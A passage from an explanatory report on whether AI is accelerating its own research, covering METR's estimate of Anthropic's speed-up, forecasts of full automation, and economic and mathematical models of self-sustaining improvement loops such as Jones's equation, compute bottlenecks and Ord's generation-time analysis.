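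### How much faster Anthropic is progressing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure how fast a company's models are improving, which none of these tests does. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

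METR estimated that Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic may really have sped up more than its competitors, but METR also considered the possibilities that Anthropic's earlier progress had been understated or that Anthropic tuned its models less closely to benchmarks.

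METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the earlier rate.

Readers can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The published index covers well-specified tasks, and many of its benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Developers could make such estimates easier to check by publishing the figures that Cunningham and colleagues suggest: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside each company, how the company divides its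 research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calculates how much more productive researchers would have to be for progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation uses effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms in one number. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain between two models as the extra computing power developers would have needed to match the newer model using the older one's algorithms. If the newer model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

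If computing power and algorithms each contribute half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.

Researchers need experiments as well as ideas to improve algorithms. If labour and experiments matter equally and the computing power for experiments does not grow faster, researchers must be four times as productive to double the pace of algorithmic progress, and nine times to triple it. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers are now about ten times as productive as they would be without AI, which is close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally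 report.

That agreement is weak support, because people tend to overestimate their own speed-up and the answer depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If experiments mattered less than labour, a smaller gain in productivity would be enough for the same overall speed-up. Either way, a large gain for each researcher produces a much smaller gain in overall progress, which may be why a company can report eight times as much code while its models improve only twice as fast.

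Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires AI to have doubled the pace of progress. The company told prospective shareholders in November 2026 that it might soon reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models in July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

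### What people still do

METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting this might soon change.

People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. They also divide the company's computing power between projects and approve the release of new models. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how the work can be split. It concerned whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents then closed 97% of the gap, using 800 combined hours of work and about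 $18,000 of computing power.

The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic sells. So a high score in the experiment didn't by itself show that the agents had solved the practical problem.

In a narrower test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up real training. The results do show that models can far surpass people once somebody has set the goal and chosen the test.

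Anthropic argues that automating incremental work may be enough to automate most AI progress, because major ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI could do much of the work while people supply the occasional redesign. But people would still limit the pace if they had to choose among many more proposals than they could properly judge. Anthropic says its staff already have more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

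### Forecasts of full automation

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path to automated research, in which AI first helps with coding, then takes over parts of projects, and finally runs whole research cycles. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about when AI research would be automated, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

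People at those companies see newer models and more internal data, but they may also be more optimistic about technology they chose to build. The sample can't show which matters more, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues recruited seven of them through their publications on the subject. Four participants proposed tracking progress by the length of tasks AI can complete, from one or two hours at the time to research projects of 40 hours or more. A year later, the best public models had covered much of that range on METR's tests, though those tasks are easier to check than most research.

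In 2025 METR wrote that, if trends held, AI agents might in under a decade match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. Several later forecasts give much earlier dates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

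Both forecasts extend short trends. Jaffe and Sherburn base their three-month doubling time on less than a year of models and on tasks that don't include choosing the problem, and they call their calculation naive. Cautious forecasts have also been wrong recently. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. The technical workers in METR's survey expected less than full automation. Their median forecast was that AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, up from twice as valuable in March 2026.

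## Whether the improvement loop sustains itself, 2017–2026

If AI soon becomes able to do all AI research, progress will probably jump at first, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it has human employees. Progress may not keep speeding up without more chips or staff, mainly because most fields need more and more research for each new advance as the easy discoveries run out.

### Three objections from diminishing returns

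François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a broad version of the objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a mind can achieve only what its body, upbringing and surroundings allow. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive long, and people solve most problems with language, books and tools made by others. An AI that improved its own design would still depend on what it could try out in the world. Chollet also pointed out that science already improves its own tools, yet he thought its progress had been roughly steady even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially.

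Surroundings alone can't explain why people have science, since chimpanzees live on the same planet and have none. An AI that does AI research also needs less from the outside world than a biologist does, because it can write code and train trial models on the company's own computers. Chollet's objection still partly applies, because the computing power needed to train those models could limit progress. His comparison with science is weaker, because better software would let an automated laboratory run more AI researchers on the same machines, whereas better instruments did not produce more scientists.

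The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured diminishing returns to research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep progress steady.

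The chip figures also give defenders of the loop some support. The research workforce grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chips went through about 20 doublings. Each doubling of research therefore came with nearly five doublings of the product. If chips could do the research that improves chips, each doubling would add more researchers than the next one required. Most fields have done much worse, and for the economy as a whole the ratio is only about a third.

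Thorstad draws on the same kind of evidence and adds that computing power has grown exponentially, while performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has improved roughly linearly. A self-improving AI might therefore gain less and less ability from each additional unit of computing power.

Equal steps need not stop the loop, because if each step made research a fixed percentage more productive, the gains would compound. Whether the loop continued would then depend on how large that percentage was compared with the growing difficulty of research. Thorstad is right that believers in an intelligence explosion have to supply evidence that the gains would be large enough, and economists have only recently begun trying to provide it.

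### When extra researchers outpace harder problems

Most of the recent models start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI and leaving out a constant, it gives the rate at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A now stands for algorithmic efficiency and L for research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before.

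With a fixed human staff, the returns exponent is 1 − β. Growth then fades whenever β is above zero, as it has been in the industries economists have studied.

Now suppose AI replaces the staff. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives:

dA/dt = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

The returns exponent has risen to 1 + λ − β. It is above 1, and growth accelerates, whenever λ is greater than β.

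Eth and Davidson's toy model of AI researchers who write papers fits this equation with λ equal to 1. In the version where progress fades, β is about 1.6, and in the runaway version it is about 0.6. If duplicated work lowered λ to 0.6, progress would barely accelerate even in the runaway version.

The equation includes the number of researchers but not how good they are. A better model might be worth more than two copies of a worse one, which would strengthen the loop. It also leaves out experiments and any work that only people can do, both of which could weaken the loop.

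### Estimates for software and chips

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from historical data. When progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson call this ratio r, and the loop accelerates if r is above 1. Epoch AI had estimated it at about 1.4 for image recognition but only about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Eth and Davidson concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automated AI research.

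In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 for the ratio, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also estimated how much the first automated researchers would speed up progress and how far software was from its ultimate limits. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

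Their forecast applies only if AI fully automates the research. Forecasts that don't assume this are lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

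AI could also speed up its own progress by improving hardware. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, published *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could keep progress accelerating by itself.

| What AI improves | Chance that this loop alone is enough |
|---|---|
| Software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% |
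| Chip production | about 80% |

The hardware loops are more likely to sustain themselves than the software loop, even though software is the easiest of the three to change. Chips have shown milder diminishing returns, and a second factory adds to output even if nobody has a new idea. But the hardware loops are slower. The percentages are judgements supported by qualitative arguments, and Forethought described the mathematics as forthcoming.

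### Loops that strengthen one another

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (April 2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy in which advances in one area of research make other areas more productive. They find that several loops can accelerate together even if none would do so alone.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to enough extra research to improve them by another 6%, after allowing for problems getting harder. By itself, this loop fades, because the next gains are 3.6% and 2.2%. Now suppose chips behave the same way, and a 10% gain in either algorithms or chips also produces a 5% gain in the other. If both improve by 10%, each then improves by another 11%, with 6% coming from its own loop and 5% from the other's. That is more than the initial 10%, so the gains grow.

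Better AI also raises economic output, part of which pays for more chips and research. Within a single company, revenue from a better model can pay for them too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens and could speed up AI even if the wider economy changed little.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues estimate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research would contribute about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, output goes to infinity within six years. If automation were only just above the threshold for explosive growth, however,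 this could take many decades.

The 13% figure depends on the assumption that no task can hold back all the others. Suppose AI takes over 13% of the tasks in a process and does 100 times as much of each as people did, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If no task can hold back all the others, output roughly doubles, and another hundredfold increase in AI work raises it by a further 82%. If the process instead needs every task in fixed proportions, output can rise by only 15%, however much AI work there is.

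Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks matter in reality. Because of them, each additional AI worker contributes less as AI labour becomes abundant, an effect they call "endogenous dampening". But they say AI may keep taking over new tasks fast enough to make up for this.

### More copies or more capable ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI on research. Greater efficiency lets the same computing power do more of the work AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper treats research tasks as complements, meaning that plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

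If people are still needed for 20% of research tasks and the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, a human staff that concentrates on that 20% can support at most five times its original output. Running more copies of the AI doesn't raise this limit, but a more capable model that reduces the human share to 10% raises it to ten times. If doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, the limits are higher, perhaps 25 and 100 times, but more copies still can't raise them.

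Jones's equation with AI labour assumes that AI can do everything, so it describes growth after the human share has reached zero. Until then, the loop may depend mostly on how quickly more capable AI reduces that share. A large rise in algorithmic efficiency could do little for research if it only produced cheaper copies of a model that still lacked a necessary skill.

### Experiments with a fixed supply of chips

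A fully automated laboratory would still need computers for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold while the supply of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a hundredth as much computing power for testing ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how well labour could make up for this shortage. If it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes and enough labour can compensate for fixed computing power, but if it is below 1, they are complements and progress reaches a ceiling.

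The following figures assume that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They could do this because the relative price of chips and researchers changed, and a company that can easily replace one with the other will use much more of whichever becomes cheaper.

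Computing power and labour were substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that accounted for leading AI systems having grown much larger. The difference comes from what counts as an experiment. If a laboratory has ten times as much computing power but its leading model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run ten times as many small experiments but no more full-sized ones than before.

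The result therefore depends on whether researchers can learn most of what they need from small models. If they can, cheap AI labour could find many improvements without more chips. If ideas must be tested at full size, experiments would soon hold up the loop. Data from four companies can't determine which case is correct, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that both sides rely on weak data and badly specified models. They find some evidence of increasing returns in software research but consider it highly uncertain. The most direct test would be for a company to randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to its teams. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI. Companies could also ask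 research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. A reader of Ho and Whitfill's post thought it would be better to study why AI cannot yet do certain research tasks, for example because it needs too much data or doesn't keep learning on the job.

In July 2026, METR reported a test of how a larger budget affects AI agents' progress. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% improvement by human contributors had cost roughly $2,500. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and find little more by searching further.

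In terms of Jones's equation, λ fell towards zero as AI labour increased. If this happened throughout AI research, cheaper copies would not keep the loop going. But the agents' curve comes from a single run on a program that people had already worked hard to improve. A more capable model might also find improvements that these agents could not reach, so the result is better evidence about the value of extra copies than about the value of better models.

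### Algorithms that need larger models

A shortage of chips could also limit what a laboratory gains from the algorithms it discovers. One widely used estimate is that algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill argues that this figure may be about ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to use more computing power, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

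In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from models and measured the effect. They found that several improvements together can save less than multiplying their separate savings would suggest. Some of the gain also depended on model size, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network, was greater in larger models. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, algorithms for the main stage of training became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest.

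A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might therefore improve more slowly than the historical record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

ability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles the system's ability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Even if AI automated the research completely, it could make discoveries that its own computers were too small to use.

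The historical pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies expected to train larger models each year, so they had good reason to develop algorithms that worked best at large scale. They also couldn't test an algorithm that needed more computing power than they had. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware might instead look for methods that get more from small training runs, as some university laboratories do, but nobody knows how much it would find.

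More chips would relieve all these limits, but adding them takes money, electricity and public consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A software loop that still needed larger training runs would advance only as fast as new data centres could be built.

### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling every bottleneck by asking how much more research effort a better model makes possible. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

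return to research × response of research effort to ability × response of ability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is again the ratio λ/β, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. They estimate the response of ability to efficiency at 6.5, based on the relationship between the index and training compute. Tripling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds about seven points to the index. This calculation already includes Thorstad's observation that ability rises in equal steps as computing power multiplies.

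The response of research effort to ability must therefore be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Suppose, for example, that algorithms have just become three times as efficient. With a return of 1, the next tripling takes the same time only if research effort also triples. The improved algorithms added about seven points of ability, so each point must bring about 15% more effort. If it brings more, the next tripling comes sooner.

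Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic's loop would be self-sustaining if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised research productivity by 15%.

### The estimate of 9%

No study has measured this response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. There was then no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required almost a twelvefold rise.

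The true figure for that period is probably lower still. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's trial with programmers showed. The fourfold figure also measures only how much more people produce, and research effort includes experiments as well. If labour and experiments matter equally and AI doesn't increase the number of experiments, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which works out to about 4% per point.

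However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose the first eight points made research 1.4 times as productive and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. The response would have risen from about 4% per point to 13%. Amdahl's law makes such a rise plausible, since each further task AI takes over saves a larger share of the remaining time. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

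By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain, which is similar to the rise needed to reach the threshold. But that gain came from newer models that had probably gained more than 16 points, and it again covers only labour.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, and the required response varies greatly with the estimate used. The table keeps their assumption that research effort triples each year.

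| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (their assumption) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself, but at the lowest it would fall far short. Research effort may also be growing faster than the table assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to its own coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If algorithms did not improve faster to match, the return to research has fallen and the threshold has risen.

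Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but appears to be strengthening, and they don't rule out that it will soon sustain itself. Their conclusion that it probably doesn't yet do so is reasonable but fragile, because it depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, which outsiders haven't been able to measure well since 2024.

### Acceleration that runs out

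Faster progress would not show that the threshold had been passed. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI ability could raise research productivity, and χ (chi) is the share of that increase that remains after testing, review and the other stages of building a new model. σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the simple model with AI labour, R equals λ/β. Small gains grow from one round to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

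More money, chips or staff can speed up progress without changing R, and a loop that has only just crossed the threshold looks much like ordinary progress at first. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before could therefore reflect either a weak loop or a self-sustaining one.

Bottlenecks in the organisation matter as much as the ability of the model. If a is 4 and σ is 2.5, but slow review and testing let only half of the potential gain through, R is 0.8. If the company improves its procedures so that three-quarters gets through, R rises to 1.2 with the same AI. People can remain part of such a loop, provided they don't slow it down too much. Improvements that pass between companies can also raise R above 1 for the whole industry, even when no single company's own R is above 1.

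A system that crosses the threshold can fall back below it. In Burtsev's main example, progress gets harder as AI nears the limit of the current approach, and σ doubles by the halfway point. If the realised gain, χa, stayed at 3, R would start at 1.5, fall to 1 a third of the way to the limit, and reach 0.75 at halfway. Once R fell below 1, the system would keep improving but would no longer speed itself up. A new architecture could move the limit further away and start another period of acceleration. So even if small changes sustained the loop for a while, it might need an occasional radical redesign to continue.

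### Acceleration in narrow skills

The loop only needs AI to get better at improving algorithms, not at medicine, management or anything else. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, these broader abilities aren't part of the condition for acceleration.

Algorithmic progress could speed up while growth in broad ability slowed, if each improvement in algorithms added less to broad ability than the one before. Suppose three successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take six, four and three months, and add four, two and one points to some measure of broad ability. Broad ability then rises by 0.67 points a month during the first doubling, 0.5 during the second and 0.33 during the third.

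This might happen because a computer can check whether a training program runs faster but cannot easily check whether a business plan is wise. AI may also need data about the practical world that better algorithms cannot replace. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering poor material out of the training text seems to help only once. AI might be able to create new training exercises indefinitely, but mainly in subjects where it can check the answers.

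The same difference exists within AI research, where a faster program is much easier to verify than a better architecture. This is one reason Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts. METR's finding that models failed to design useful evaluations fits this pattern.

A narrow acceleration would still affect the world. Mathematics, software and some parts of chemistry also have answers that computers can check, so they might advance extremely quickly while other fields changed slowly. The acceleration might also broaden, because an AI searching only for higher benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while in use, and that would help in almost every field.

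## How the size and duration of each step shape growth, 2026

Most economic models of AI improving AI treat progress as continuous, so each gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, developers must finish a change, test it and often train a new model before the gain can help with further research. Ord argued in August 2026 that this delay, called the generation time, largely determines which kinds of runaway growth are possible.

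He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, each round takes about a tenth of a second, and the volume climbs in steps so short that a smooth equation describes the result well enough. But one turn of the loop in AI research can last months or years, and a smooth equation then doesn't show whether growth is speeding up because each turn adds more ability or because each turn takes less time.

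### Larger gains or shorter turns

Suppose each turn takes a year and adds the square of the system's present ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million after five years. If ability grew continuously under the same rule, dA/dt = A², it would go to infinity after one year, but with yearly steps it always stays finite. Only a finite number of turns fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount.

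How often a system can use its gains matters much more when growth is accelerating. The table shows ability after one year, again starting from 1, for two values of the returns exponent r.

| How often gains feed back | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Every three months | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Every month | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Continuously | 2.7 | infinite |

Ord's main theorem covers loops in which both the gain and the duration can change from turn to turn. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth turn and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. Ability passes every bound within a finite time if and only if both of these hold:

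- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows to infinity

The proof has three cases. If the durations add up to infinity, only finitely many turns can finish by any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the gains have a finite total, even infinitely many turns cannot raise ability by more than that total. If the durations have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many turns fit into a finite time and raise ability past any given level.

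Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies ability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth turn it is a number with 620 digits. But the durations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, add up to infinity, so ability is still finite on every date. In the second, the nth turn is slightly shorter, at 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n. The gains still add up to infinity, but the durations add up to a finite total, so ability becomes infinite after about 100.6 years.

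The example that fails the test would still change the world far sooner. Its ability reaches a 620-digit number in little more than two years, when the other system's ability has only about tripled. The other system's ability is still only about 70 halfway to the date when it becomes infinite. So whether a curve ever goes to infinity is a poor guide to how fast it rises over any period that matters to people.

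### Doublings that keep getting shorter

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI took over the work of improving computers. In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Solomonoff's equations also include money. The computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years at first, and developers spend a fixed amount each year on machines that add to the work of human computer scientists. If a year's spending at the starting price buys AI capacity equal to the whole community of human computer scientists, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than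 five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinite result as a sign that the equations would break down before then, because they depended on new technologies continuing to replace old ones, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec models computers that produce the knowledge used to improve computers. If total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, perhaps because computers become both more powerful and more numerous, growth reaches infinity in a finite time. The same contrast appears in generation times. If the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, the total time grows without limit as generations are added. If it works n² times as fast, all the generations together take only about 1.64 times as long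 as the first.

Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, narrowed the border between the two cases. If x starts at 1 at time 0, the equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives extremely fast growth that never becomes infinite, but squaring the part in brackets makes x infinite at time 1. At time 0.5 the two curves have reached 1.9 and 2.7, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data, but at time 0.9 they have reached 4.3 and about 8,100.

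Real generation times almost certainly have a minimum. If Solomonoff's doublings can never take less than three months, they last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also lasts 3 months.

| Months from the start | Ability with no minimum | Ability with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | infinite | 32 |
| 60 | – | 512 |

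The two histories are identical until month 45, three months before ability in one of them becomes infinite. After that, ability in the other grows exponentially, sixteenfold a year. This growth is exponential only because each turn still doubles ability. If each turn added a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear, and if the percentage gain kept rising from turn to turn, growth would still be faster than exponential.

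### Quick edits and slow training runs

Doubling ability once a month gives the same growth as raising it by about 2.3% a day. But the daily loop can speed up more, because the system can use each gain almost immediately to look for the next.

Burtsev reached a similar conclusion with a separate model of delayed feedback. In this model, a small extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R, the reproduction number, in each development cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. With monthly cycles, the limit is about 130-fold. More staff and chips can bring a developer closer to the limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher R can raise it.

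Small edits usually have shorter cycles. In Ord's examples, a loop of scaffold design takes seconds, improving training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method takes decades. In practice, scaffold edits take longer than seconds because they have to be tested. AIDE², for instance, averaged about one rewrite every two hours.

The faster loops also tend to run out of gains sooner. Ord thinks an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may improve somewhat but is very unlikely to take off while the model inside stays the same. Suppose the best possible scaffold makes any model 1.5 times as capable, and a new model with twice the ability arrives every six months. Daily edits might yield most of the extra 50% within weeks and then stall until the next model. After two years, the system is 24 times as capable as the first model alone. Making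 the edits ten times faster doesn't change that figure, but getting a new model every three months raises it to 384.

A radical redesign can bring a larger gain or open up new room for small edits. But a new architecture usually needs a training run before it can help, and these runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimated that runs longer than about nine months don't make sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and that the trend would reach this limit around 2027. By the same calculation, the limit would fall to between four and five months if algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold.

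A developer can also use better algorithms to shorten training. If an improvement halves the computing power that training needs, the developer can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining raises this to six, because one of the doublings goes into shortening the training run.

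That estimate of a minor delay assumes that training runs have been shrinking all along. Forethought also modelled a case in which AI suddenly takes over research when training runs still last 100 days. In that case, software reaches infinity after 16 months instead of five. Both calculations assume that training time keeps falling towards zero, which Ord doubts. On the other hand, the first treats software research and training as separate stages, although a company can work on the next set of algorithms while its current model trains. Some improvements, such as better tools, need no retraining.

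### From human pace to machine pace

Ord considers it quite plausible that each turn will go on improving ability by a fixed proportion while the generation time falls to some minimum. Growth would then pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, turns get shorter, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
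3. The generation time nears its minimum, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. The remaining improvements get harder to find, and ability levels off.

If ability doubled once a year in the first phase and once a month in the third, annual growth would rise from twofold to 4,096-fold. Growth in the third phase would be fast even though the growth rate would no longer be rising. A fixed delay wouldn't guarantee slow growth either. In the strongest of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without feedback, even though the delay is always half a year. He chose the numbers to illustrate how the equations behave, not to forecast dates.

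The final phase could begin well below the highest possible intelligence. Silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data or some weakness in the AI that started the loop might each set an earlier limit. Ord adds that different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels.

### What the measure leaves out

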